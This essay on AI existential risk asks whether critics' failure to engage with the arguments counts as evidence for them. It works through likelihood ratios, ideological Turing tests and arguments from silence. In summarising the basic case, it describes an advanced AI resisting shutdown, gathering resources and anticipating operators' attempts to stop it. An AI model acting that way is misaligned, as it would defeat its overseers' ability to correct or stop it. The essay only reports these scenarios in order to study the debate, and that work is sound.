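# "Have They Engaged with the Arguments?" as a Test of Expert Disagreement about AI Risk

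## The claim that critics have not engaged with the arguments

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and did much to create modern AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, is dismissive of the risk. In this report, Advocates are people who argue that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and that much more should be done about it. Skeptics are people who think the risk is very low or the case for it is weak, however much they have read. Someone who cannot settle the question alone will look for other signs of which group is more likely to be right. Advocates often cite Skeptics' failure to engage with the arguments as one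 such sign.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading AI textbook, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that reasonable objections to the worry might exist, but that "I have yet to see such an objection" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020). Krueger (2023), an AI researcher, writes more bluntly in *Facing ai extinction*, a short piece for New Scientist, that AI researchers "are themselves often ignorant of arguments for AI x-risk" (existential risk). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that many eminent scientists are gravely concerned, while others "wave the concerns aside without articulating much in the way of counterargument."

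Engagement here means taking in an argument, understanding it and responding to its content, whatever one concludes. The engagement test is the practice of treating critics' failure to engage as a reason to discount them, or even to believe the position they reject.

### Which arguments

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), and Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), present roughly the following basic case. Companies are trying to build machines that match or exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, and no known scientific principle rules such machines out. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine may pursue a different objective from the one its makers intended. Greater intelligence will not fix this, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined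 with almost any final goal (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"). Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, since it can achieve little if it is off or powerless ("instrumental convergence"). A machine smarter than its operators could anticipate their attempts to stop it. There is still no reliable method for making such a machine act as people intend, and a loss of control may be permanent, but competition between companies and between countries pushes them to build it anyway.

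Advocates differ in how much of this argument they rely on and how strong a conclusion they draw. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier describes their version as one in which an AI improves itself so fast that a single system soon outclasses all of humanity, and extinction follows almost inevitably. Most other safety researchers, by Collier's account, doubt that runaway process but still see a real chance that increasingly capable and independent AIs take over. The philosopher Richard Chappell asks readers to accept much less. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he holds that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to warrant urgent research and precaution. A critic might therefore have a good answer to the runaway version and none to Chappell's, and even if nobody could answer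 Chappell, that would do little to support the claim that extinction is nearly certain. Slate Star Codex defends Russell's harsh treatment of critics partly on the ground that Russell is arguing for something much weaker than the scenarios Bostrom focuses on.

### Silence, poor replies and convergence

Advocates argue from a lack of engagement in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the same writer often uses more than one.

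The simplest version of this claim is an argument from silence, which holds that because critics have offered no answer, there probably isn't a good one. Russell complains that Skeptics "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligent AI will never arrive. The most careful version comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, though he was writing about how soon "transformative AI" might arrive and whether this could be the most important century in history, rather than about catastrophe. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky recounts that he and his colleagues first took the key arguments to AI researchers and economists, but found that they could not state the arguments clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting them. He and his colleagues then produced technical reports and commissioned outside experts to review them. If good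 rebuttals exist, Karnofsky concludes, "we haven't found them yet." His version is considerably stronger than an appeal to silence alone because he looked for rebuttals. He also acknowledges that the silence could mislead, since people with devastating counterarguments may find the whole subject too silly to address.

Critics often do reply, and are then told that they have missed the point. In 2016, for example, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AI researchers and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The poll had one question, about when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni inferred that few experts saw a threat because 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, answered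 that Etzioni "is not even addressing" what had made the book influential, its account of why superintelligent AI might go badly and why work to prevent that should start early. Bostrom had written that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be close. Russell had himself answered Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years". In a response printed below their article, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous insult to Bostrom and defended the value of bringing data to the question. His only comment on the arguments themselves was that the two sides differed over details and that time would tell.

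Many others have made similar complaints. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, said that some participants in an Edge.org discussion of *Superintelligence* "probably haven't had time to read" the book. Russell lists replies he considers hardly worth refuting, including that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Bengio, another Turing Award winner, says that many of the reassuring arguments he hears are intuitions, held with great certainty but without a convincing chain of reasoning. For instance, people tell him that AI lacks "true" intelligence, when the danger depends on what the system can do. *Rebutting skeptical arguments about AI existential risks*, by the campaign group PauseAI, concludes that skeptical arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning".

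The remaining form is the argument from convergence, which holds that people who study the case closely mostly end up accepting it, so it is probably sound. This tends to appear in print as personal testimony. Karnofsky reports that after going into the details he believed his hypothesis "more strongly than before." Krueger says that before 2012 he knew some of the arguments but assumed researchers must have good reasons for not worrying; ten years in the field convinced him that the main reasons were cultural and historical. To form an argument, these accounts need the further claim that they are typical of people who look closely.

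### How behavior can be evidence

All three forms treat what people do, or fail to do, as evidence about whether an argument is good. The standard measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you ring a friend's doorbell and nobody answers. This was certain to happen if the house is empty. If your friend is home, say there was a 20 percent chance of it, because she may be asleep or in the garden. The likelihood ratio in favor of an empty house is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. You multiply your starting odds by this ratio, so if you thought she was equally likely to be in or out, the odds are now 5 to 1 that she is out, a probability of about 83 percent. If you then learn that the bell is broken, the ratio becomes 1, because nobody would have answered either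 way, and the lack of an answer is no longer evidence that she is out.

The argument from silence is that critics' lack of response to the case for AI risk is evidence that the case is sound. How strong this evidence is depends on how often critics would have stayed quiet if the case were unsound. The same is true of poor replies, since people also give bad reasons for rejecting bad arguments.

### The reasoning in numbered steps

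Put together, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Most experts who dissent from the case for serious AI risk have not engaged with its arguments.
2. Experts who do engage mostly come to agree.
3. The best explanation for that agreement is that the arguments are good.
4. So dissent from experts who have not engaged deserves little weight.

Silence and poor replies are the evidence for premise 1, and convergence is the evidence for premise 2. Not every Advocate who complains about critics would accept all four steps. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, say in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that expert disagreement does not establish their thesis. They say readers should judge the arguments for themselves and treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought.

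Premise 1 is false if most dissenting experts have understood the arguments and have answers to them, including unpublished ones. Advocates can cite surveys to support the premise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. But that figure covers everyone surveyed, while the premise is only about dissenters. It also measures whether people recognize a term, and someone could have thought about whether machines would resist shutdown without knowing the term. A collection of bad replies, such as the section of Russell's book titled "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", can't establish the premise either if the collector picked the worst ones.

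*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) illustrates how mixed the picture might be. It reports interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought their movement overrated the problem. The idea for the interviews came from casual conversations within the movement. Trötzmüller thought some of the doubters in those conversations reasoned well, while others were unaware that their arguments had already been convincingly refuted. Of the people interviewed, 40 percent said they had spent 100 hours or more reading, thinking or talking about the subject. The interviewees were volunteers from online groups, and more than half did not work with AI at all, so the interviews are weak evidence about AI experts. If dissenting experts resembled the 40 percent, premise 1 would be hard to defend.

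Premise 2 could fail in two ways. First, many people may engage with the arguments and remain unconvinced. When Chappell asked readers who disagreed which premise they rejected, a commenter called fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1 percent and denied that progress in current language models was progress toward it. fergusq added that even at 1 percent, AI safety would be a poor use of effort because it is neither neglected nor tractable. Chappell replied that a decade of startling progress deserves a higher estimate than an ordinary one. After several more exchanges, fergusq reported having heard no argument that would change this view. One person's response does not establish what most people conclude, but testing the premise would require counting such cases. Second, those who engage may mostly agree because they already agreed, or leaned that way,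 before they started. Knowing what well-read people believe now does not show whether they changed their minds, as "come to agree" implies.

Even if the well-read do agree, premise 3 fails if something other than the quality of the arguments better explains their agreement. Unconvinced people may stop listening early, leaving mostly believers to hear the rest. Newcomers may pick up the views of the people they work with or hope to work for. People may also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with any new argument. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalls that he had read books on AI safety and knew some of the arguments, but did not take them seriously until he saw from ChatGPT how fast the field was moving and began to think about his children's and grandchild's future. Since the arguments he already knew had not been enough to persuade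 him, his change of mind is weaker evidence for them than it first appears, though they may still be good arguments that he was slow to appreciate.

Step 4 is meant to follow from the other three, but it can be false even if they are all true. Someone who has never read the case for AI risk may still know something relevant to its conclusion, such as how AI systems behave in practice or how often past predictions of technological disaster have come true. If that knowledge makes the conclusion unlikely, their dissent carries some weight even though they haven't engaged with the arguments. And even if an uninformed "no" is weak evidence, it doesn't follow that Advocates are probably right, because discounting a critic's opinion adds no evidence for the Advocates' view.

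Skeptics could use the same four steps against people who worry about AI risk, and some do complain that the other side fails to engage. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that they want to engage with their critics but that "there is no standard argument to respond to", and that Yudkowsky and Soares meet contrary evidence by insisting that their theory allowed for it all along. Collier, who takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously, also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "shadowboxing against opponents they've been bored of for decades".

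## What engagement is, and how it differs from being persuaded

A person may go through four steps in coming to believe an argument's conclusion: exposure, understanding, response and persuasion. Engagement consists of the first three, and persuasion is separate from it. Exposure means encountering the argument, whether in a book, a talk or a conversation. Understanding means grasping what the argument claims and how its parts are supposed to support the conclusion. Response means working out which parts to accept, which to reject, and why. Persuasion means a change of belief toward the conclusion, whatever caused it.

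People can stop after any step. Someone might sit through a lecture on AI risk and leave thinking the worry is about robots that hate us, in which case they have been exposed to the argument but haven't understood it. A student might explain instrumental convergence correctly in an exam, and so understand it, but never respond by asking whether it is true. The commenter fergusq, who told Richard Chappell which premise to reject, responded at length and remained unpersuaded.

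People also skip steps. They respond to arguments they have misunderstood, as Russell complains, or accept a conclusion without understanding the case for it, perhaps because the speaker was impressive or all their friends believe it.

A researcher who works out why an argument fails but never writes it down has still engaged with it, though nobody searching the published record would know.

### When "engaged" comes to mean "agrees"

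The engagement test fails if the definition of engagement includes being persuaded. Premise 2 was that experts who engage mostly come to agree. Suppose an Advocate counts people as having engaged only once they are convinced. Then everyone who has engaged will agree, whether the arguments are good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as with the broken doorbell, and the agreement is no evidence that the arguments are good.

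The philosopher Antony Flew called this move "no true Scotsman". Someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears about a Scotsman who does, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. Counterexamples can't refute the new claim, but only because it no longer describes what Scotsmen actually eat.

Few people would adopt such a definition openly, but they tend to slip into it one case at a time. A critic reads an introductory article and isn't convinced, so someone recommends the book. The critic reads the book, still isn't convinced, and is told that the real arguments are in some long online discussions. The people making these recommendations may be sincere, and may even be right about what the critic has missed. But if they would stop only when the critic agreed, no Skeptic could ever count as informed.

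A milder fault is to apply a fair standard only to dissenters. Suppose 100 people read the case for AI risk. Fifty agree with it and 50 don't, and 20 people in each group have misread something important. If you check everyone and exclude those who misread, 30 of the remaining 60 agree, or 50 percent. If you check only the dissenters, because only their disagreement with the case seems to need explaining, 50 of the remaining 80 agree, or about 63 percent. If you count only the convinced as having engaged, the figure is 100 percent, even if the case convinced only three people.

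The remedy is to set the standard of engagement before looking at what the person concluded, and to hold believers to it too. In practice, the critic's conclusion is usually already known, and is often the reason for asking about engagement, so the next best thing is to ask whether the same gap in engagement would disqualify someone who accepted the arguments. If a Skeptic's opinion doesn't count because she hasn't read Bostrom, the opinion of an Advocate who hasn't read him doesn't count either.

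People can complain about critics without reasoning in a circle. In a comment on Noosphere89's LessWrong forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025), a user called Raemon recalls reading critics' replies over several years and thinking that they had missed the main points. Raemon counts these critics as having engaged, but badly. Raemon also says that some critics have since dealt with most of the real points, though their counterarguments were unconvincing. Raemon therefore accepts that a critic can be well informed and still disagree.

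### Ways of measuring engagement

Hours spent mainly measure exposure, though they are easy to count and don't depend on what the person concluded. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain to give reasons for and against their own position on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. People who said they often researched the topic were no better at producing reasons that the other side would accept, and neither were people who said they often discussed it with opponents. This suggests that hours are a poor substitute for checking what someone has understood. It doesn't show that study is useless, because these habits were self-reported and plenty of people who read a lot about a subject read mostly their own side. An hours standard is also easy to move, since if 10 hours didn't convince a critic, one can always say that it takes 50.

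Vocabulary is quicker to check, which is presumably why the survey about instrumental convergence asked about it. But a vocabulary test overlooks people who understand the idea and don't know the term, and it passes people who have only learned the term. It also favors Insiders, who coined most of the terms.

An accurate summary is much better evidence of understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Brand and colleagues quote, recommends restating an opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". But a summary doesn't show that someone has responded to the argument, because a good journalist can summarize a view without having any opinion of it. Believers who grade the summary may also find fault with it because they know a Skeptic wrote it, which would make the test circular again.

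In a 2011 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way around this that he called the Ideological Turing Test. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, by having a person try to pass for a believer in a view they reject. Caplan was responding to a boast by another economist, Paul Krugman, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Advocates often say much the same about Skeptics. Caplan answered that such a claim could be tested. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would then do the same with five libertarians.

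Caplan also argues that a position is more likely to be right if being able to explain it correctly leads almost automatically to accepting it, and less likely if people can explain it and still disagree. This version of premise 2 could turn out to be false, because the test measures understanding separately from agreement. Even if people who understand a position do tend to accept it, that isn't conclusive evidence that it is right, because people who like a view are more willing to learn it well.

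In two large experiments similar to Caplan's test, neither side did clearly better. Brand and colleagues had 1,200 other people rate the reasons without knowing who had written them. An opponent's reason passed if believers agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. Between 54 and 71 percent passed, depending on the topic. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were lying. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance, even when judging statements that claimed to come from their own party. So on these topics, at least among ordinary members of the public, a boast like Krugman's would have been wrong whichever side had made it. However, a study by Mike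 Yeomans, which Experimental History cites, found that people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

Even a pass may show little understanding when the test is so short. Most Americans have heard both parties' slogans all their lives, and a Skeptic who had read one newspaper article could probably write 100 plausible words about being worried about AI. Experimental History suggests asking for longer statements or letting the judges ask questions. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for the reasons believers would give rather than good reasons, so a participant could pass by repeating the popular arguments without knowing the strongest ones.

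Failing an ideological Turing test may not show much either. When the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal, more readers thought he failed than succeeded. Somin blames this partly on readers knowing in advance that he was a libertarian, and partly on his avoiding aggressive rhetoric (*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). A Skeptic might similarly understand the argument well but fail to sound like a LessWrong user.

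Making the test much harder to fix these problems brings back the circularity. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a version in which you must defend the opposing view at length before experts, without tricks, against every argument you would use yourself, and without making the other side look irrational. The essay points out that you can't pass if you have a knockdown objection to the view. A commenter replies that failing then needn't show any misunderstanding, since the view may have no good answer to the objection. I think the commenter is right, so an engagement test this hard would count anyone with a decisive refutation as not having engaged.

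The remaining standard is to ask critics which premise they reject and why. This tests response, which the other measures mostly miss, and gives the Advocate something definite to answer. But people can pick out a premise from a summary without knowing what supports it. The standard is also unfair to anyone whose doubt is spread over the whole argument. Someone who gives each of ten steps a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, rejects none of them but gives the full chain only about a 0.6 percent chance. Others reject a conclusion without going through the steps at all, which may be a sensible way to form a belief but isn't engagement with the arguments. For example, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* that his atheism rests less on delicate weighing of evidence than on whatever kept him from taking the question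 seriously to begin with.

No single measure covers all three parts of engagement. The most workable combination is probably to ask experts to summarize the arguments and say where their doubts lie, and to have believers grade the summaries without knowing who wrote them. Experts can do both tasks without agreeing with the arguments.

### The Courtier's Reply

Anyone who applies these standards assumes that a critic ought to meet one. The biologist P. Z. Myers argued in 2006 that sometimes a critic needn't. Reviewers, including the biologist H. Allen Orr, had complained that Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* ignored serious theology. Myers answered with "The Courtier's Reply", a parody based on the story of the emperor's new clothes. In it, a courtier scolds Dawkins for calling the emperor naked without having read the learned works on the emperor's boots and feathered hat. Anyone can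 see that the emperor is naked, so the learned works don't matter. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, defended the same idea on his atheist blog, arguing that if there is no creator, it makes no difference which theologian best describes the creator's grace.

Skeptics can say the same about AI risk. If a critic argues that nobody is going to build superintelligent machines, saying that she hasn't read the literature on how to control them doesn't answer her argument.

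The philosopher Eric Reitan objects in Religion Dispatches' *Can Atheists Simply Ignore Theology?* that the parody assumes the emperor is naked. He notes that Myers doesn't examine any theology to see whether it fits the description. Another atheist writer had sampled some, found it incomprehensible and concluded that it was nonsense. Reitan says he could dismiss string theory by the same reasoning.

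Dawkins's own version is more careful. As Reitan reports it, Dawkins accepts that he must answer theologians who argue that God exists, and claims only that he may ignore those who take it for granted. This is nearly right, but it sorts writings by whether they argue for the conclusion, when what matters is whether they contain evidence on the disputed point. A paper might assume that advanced AI systems are dangerous and then measure how often current ones resist being switched off. A Skeptic who thinks AI systems will never resist has a reason to read it. Dangerous Idea's *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) gives a more useful version of the principle, which is that whether a critic may ignore something depends on whether it is relevant to the critic's reasons for rejecting the view.

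An Advocate who says that a critic hasn't engaged should also be able to name the missing argument and say which of the critic's claims it undermines. In his *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr* (2007), Dennett pressed Orr to be specific, and in particular to say which religious thinkers Dawkins should have tackled. Orr's answer, on Farrell Media, named Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had suggested that believers sometimes use language in a way that differs from ordinary use. Orr wanted to know whether Dawkins rejected this, and whether he would even count such a faith as religion. Whatever one thinks of Wittgenstein, this is a much better complaint than "he hasn't read the theologians", because Dawkins could look up the argument and reply to it.

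### When one bad premise is enough

Suppose a Skeptic gives only a 5 percent chance to the premise that anyone will build machines smarter than people in the next ten years. Then her estimate of the chance that such machines cause a catastrophe in those ten years can't be more than 5 percent, however strong the rest of the case is. The other steps, such as whether the machines would resist shutdown, could only lower that number, so she can set this upper limit without reading about them.

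But this works only if the case needs the premise. Skeptic Ink's *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013) says the religious version of the dispute usually starts when an atheist argues against one conception of God and a critic answers that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated one. Similarly, a reader who rejects the idea of an AI that improves itself overnight has a good reason to stop reading a book whose argument depends on it. But by Collier's account, most safety researchers also doubt this scenario and are still worried, so the reader doesn't yet have a reason to dismiss them.

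She also needs to have seen the best case for the premise she rejects, which may not be in the book she read. How strongly she must doubt the premise depends on the claim she is denying. If she gives it a 5 percent chance of being true, that is low enough to reject the view that extinction is nearly certain. But it doesn't answer Chappell, who thinks even a 1 percent risk would call for urgent work. To get below his threshold by rejecting this one premise, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure that it is false, and it's hard to see how she could be that sure without reading quite a lot about it.

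One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib thought someone could reject a conclusion without addressing the premises, because if you are offered a proof that one equals five, you don't have to find where it divides by zero. Another reader replied that he had once dismissed conservatism and libertarianism this way, and that his views changed only when he stopped. The first reader is right about arithmetic, where we are surer of the answer than of any step in a clever proof, but nobody is that certain about how machines smarter than people would behave.

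Even a justified rejection of an argument may not show that its conclusion is false, because the conclusion could be true for some other reason. A reader who finds a false premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI will kill everyone has learned that the argument fails, but not that AI is safe.

### Four cases

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median skeptical participant worked for 80 hours, and the skeptics' final median estimate of the risk was 0.12 percent. The hours alone would show only that they had been exposed to the arguments, but the two sides could also summarize each other's arguments well. A forecaster who can do that, and can say where the case fails, has engaged with it without being persuaded. She counts against premise 2, and an Advocate who wants to exclude her needs a standard that she fails and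 most believers would pass.

But you can't tell from her final number how strong she found the arguments. Someone who moves from 0.01 percent to 0.5 percent has multiplied her odds by about 50 and is still a Skeptic. A move from 30 percent to 40 percent multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, yet it will make the arguments look much more persuasive.

A listener who leaves a single talk convinced that AI will probably kill everyone has been exposed to the arguments and persuaded by them, but may or may not have engaged with them. One talk can be enough for engagement, since the basic case fits in a paragraph. But if he can't explain why a machine might resist being switched off, or has never considered an objection, he hasn't engaged, and his agreement doesn't support premise 2. Advocates have little reason to check whether converts have engaged, because a convert's agreement doesn't seem to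 need explaining.

An engineer may never have met the term "instrumental convergence" but may have asked herself whether almost any goal would give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. If she has reached a view, she has engaged with this part of the case for AI risk, even though a vocabulary survey would record her as ignorant of it.

But she may have answered a weaker version of the argument than the published one. Perhaps she decided that machines won't fight for survival because nobody will program them with a survival instinct. The published argument doesn't depend on an instinct, because a machine that is switched off can't finish whatever task it has. One can find out by describing the situation in plain words and asking her what she thinks the machine would do.

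A reader who gives up on a book about AI risk at the first bad chapter has engaged with that chapter but not with the whole book. If the chapter contained the best available argument for something the whole case depends on, he doesn't need to read further, for the reasons above. But he has learned very little about the rest of the book if the chapter was a science-fiction story meant as an illustration.

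Most chapters fall somewhere in between, and a reader who stops after one is treating it as a sample. That can be reasonable. Dennett, writing to The New York Review of Books, defended ignoring most recent religious thought by saying he had gone through large piles of it and found almost all of it dreadful. One chapter is a much smaller sample, and it would be fairer to start with whatever Advocates consider their best work. But nobody can finish every book that argues for a surprising conclusion, so it may be sensible for a reader to stop, as long as he doesn't claim to have answered the chapters he didn't read.

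## When silence or a poor reply counts as evidence

A reader who gives up on an argument usually publishes nothing about it. If enough capable readers do the same, the argument can go years without a serious rebuttal, and its supporters may start to count this in its favor. Historians reason similarly when they conclude that a city probably had no great fire because a chronicler who wrote about everything there never mentions one. They disagree a good deal about when such reasoning works.

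The philosopher Timothy McGrew has proposed three questions for judging an argument from silence, and *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead 2018) illustrates them with example numbers. If the event had happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed? If he noticed, how likely is it that he would have written it down? If he wrote it down, how likely is it that the record would have survived to reach us? Multiplying the three answers gives a rough chance that we would have a record. If each answer is 90 percent, we would have one 73 percent of the time, and finding none raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 percent to 79 percent. But the argument can be weak even when each step is more likely than not. If each answer is 67 percent, we would have a record only 30 percent of the time, and finding none raises the probability from 50 percent to just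 59 percent.

Whether the lack of a good rebuttal supports the case for AI risk depends on what would have happened if the case were unsound. People able to see the flaw would need to have come across the case, had a reason to answer it, and got their answer to the person who now says there is none.

People who treat critics' silence as evidence can easily forget to ask whether the critics had heard the case. Secular Frontier's *Is Empathy Just Another Feeling That Can Be Suppressed if Metaphysical Naturalism Is True?* (2014) gives an example from a dispute about atheism: Barry Arrington, who wrote for the blog Uncommon Descent, treated his opponents' silence about a claim as significant without ruling out that they had never heard it. Advocates risk the same mistake when they cite the survey in which only 21 percent of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. If most experts don't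 know this part of the case, that may be a reason to discount their opinions of it, but their failure to rebut it is then almost no evidence that it can't be rebutted.

Most people hear from someone else, often an Advocate, that there are no good rebuttals, rather than searching for them themselves. Milstead discusses a Victorian argument with this structure. Walter Cassels claimed that Papias, an early bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels was relying on one man's silence about another man's silence. Such an argument has six steps that could fail instead of three. If each step is 95 percent likely to succeed, the missing report raises a 50 percent belief to 79 percent, but at 60 percent per step it raises the belief only to about 51 percent. Someone who takes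 an Advocate's word for it is in much the same position, since the Advocate also has to find the rebuttal, recognize that it is good and pass it on.

### Working the numbers

Suppose someone gives the case for AI risk a 10 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that if it is right, there is a 90 percent chance that no good rebuttal appears. The figure is below 100 percent because a mistaken objection can look good. If no good rebuttal appears, how much she should change her estimate depends on how likely that would be if the case were wrong.

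If few people bother to reply, a wrong case might go unrefuted 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Her starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14 percent. If many able people are looking for the flaw, a wrong case might go unrefuted only 10 percent of the time. The ratio is then 9, the odds become 9 to 9, and her probability rises to 50 percent.

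Suppose each critic has a 5 percent chance of finding a real flaw, explaining it well and reaching her. If the critics work independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 60 percent with ten critics and falls to about 10 percent with just 45.

In practice, critics aren't independent, because they often stay quiet for the same reason. Suppose there are 45 potential critics and a 50 percent chance that their whole profession considers the subject too silly to discuss, in which case none of them writes anything. She would then see no good rebuttal 95 percent of the time if the case is right and 55 percent of the time if it is wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.7, down from 9, so her belief rises only to 16 percent. Adding another thousand critics from the same profession would hardly change this.

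| Potential critics | Chance of no good rebuttal if the case is right | Chance of no good rebuttal if the case is wrong | Belief if none appears | Belief if one appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, independent | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 45, independent | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 45, who may all avoid the subject | 95% | 55% | 16% | 1.2% |

The last column is a useful check on anyone who treats silence as strong evidence. If the absence of a rebuttal would raise her confidence from 10 percent to 50 percent, then a good rebuttal should instead lower it to about 1 percent. An Advocate who expects the next good objection to barely change her mind can't claim much support from not having met one yet.

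### "I would have heard about it by now"

People make this kind of inference all the time. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyzed it in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates Goldberg's view with a woman in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have read about it in the newspapers. For her to know that Canada has not declared war, five conditions must hold. Some source must report on such matters, it must be good at finding and publishing them, and it must have had enough time to do so. She must not have come across such a report, and she must be in a position to come across one if it existed.

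The inference fails in Bayruns García's other example. A white worker in Detroit in the 1980s hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighborhood for no good reason. He dismisses this because he thinks he would have read about it if it were true. It is true, but his newspapers don't reliably report such things.

An Advocate who says "if there were a good rebuttal, I would have heard about it by now" can check the same conditions. Critics have had enough time to answer the older arguments, since Bostrom's book came out in 2014, but much less time to answer arguments based on the latest AI systems. It is less clear that any source reliably finds and publicizes rebuttals, because no newspaper or journal is responsible for doing so. An Advocate who mostly reads LessWrong could easily miss a good paper in a philosophy journal, which would make him more like the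 man in Detroit than the woman in Manhattan.

Skeptics also argue from silence when they say that if AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe, leading experts would have warned us by now. This argument was fairly sensible for a layperson in 2010, but it no longer works because Hinton and Bengio have both given that warning.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's idea to objections that experts ignore. Levy thinks a layperson can dismiss an objection to a scientific claim because experts would have dealt with it by now if it were any good. To do this, the layperson needs reason to believe that experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved an answer, that they would have changed their minds if it was strong enough, and that news of the change would have reached her. This reasoning works only for questions important enough to make the news, so it wouldn't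 help her with the exact date of the Santorini eruption, for example.

The broad question of AI risk is important enough, but anyone who reasons like this about it has to decide whose silence counts. A Skeptic may point out that most AI researchers have ignored Yudkowsky's arguments, and an Advocate may point out that safety researchers have ignored some Skeptic's objection. Each assumes that the experts on their own side can tell which arguments deserve an answer, but which experts can do this is a large part of what they disagree about. Levy admits that a person who dismisses bad objections to good science may be unable to tell whether she is instead dismissing good objections to bad science.

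### Why a capable critic might say nothing

Answering an argument usually takes much longer than making one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that cranks email him every day about quantum mechanics, about a famous problem in his field, and now about AI. He can't write 25,000 words on why each of them is wrong, so he has to go by whether the person seems like an idiot. If someone in his position received 100 such claims a year and gave each one 20 hours, he would spend 2,000 hours, a full working year. If he thought only one claim in a thousand was right, he would expect to work for about ten years before finding one.

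Lack of time is a weaker excuse for ignoring the case for AI risk now than it was in 2010. Hinton has endorsed it, and a busy researcher who ranks claims by who endorses them should have given it higher priority some time ago. But the case comes in many versions, and critics may expect advocates to answer a rebuttal of one by producing another.

A critic who does find the time may gain little from it. Refuting a view that most of your colleagues already reject won't impress them much or get a young researcher a job. It may even backfire. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests that arguing carefully against a conspiracy theory makes readers take conspiracy theories more seriously. A Skeptic who thinks AI risk is a distraction from real problems may keep quiet for the same reason.

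Some people have an objection but don't feel free to raise it. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticizes the standard philosophical account of what we can infer from silence for ignoring the actual circumstances of marginalized people. A mild version of her point applies to anyone with a boss. An employee who thinks the founders of her AI company are wrong about extinction might not tell them, and a student who is terrified of AI might not tell a professor who laughs about it. Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, argues that when people have social reasons not to share evidence against a belief, the evidence you have seen is probably lopsided. Social pressure can keep Advocates from hearing objections and Skeptics from hearing supporting evidence, depending on where they work.

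Advocates can also cause the silence themselves. In an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes, 1a3orn says that if the leader of a movement is abrasive, fewer people bother to read him, and his followers are then amazed that nobody can refute him. 1a3orn compares this to Nigerian prince scam emails, which are so absurd that doubters drop out early, leaving the people most likely to pay. A movement can benefit from this filtering even if everyone in it is sincere.

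The case could be wrong and still have no decisive rebuttal. Nobody can run an experiment on a machine smarter than all of humanity. Experts could examine a false prediction about such a machine for years without refuting it, because the evidence against it doesn't exist yet.

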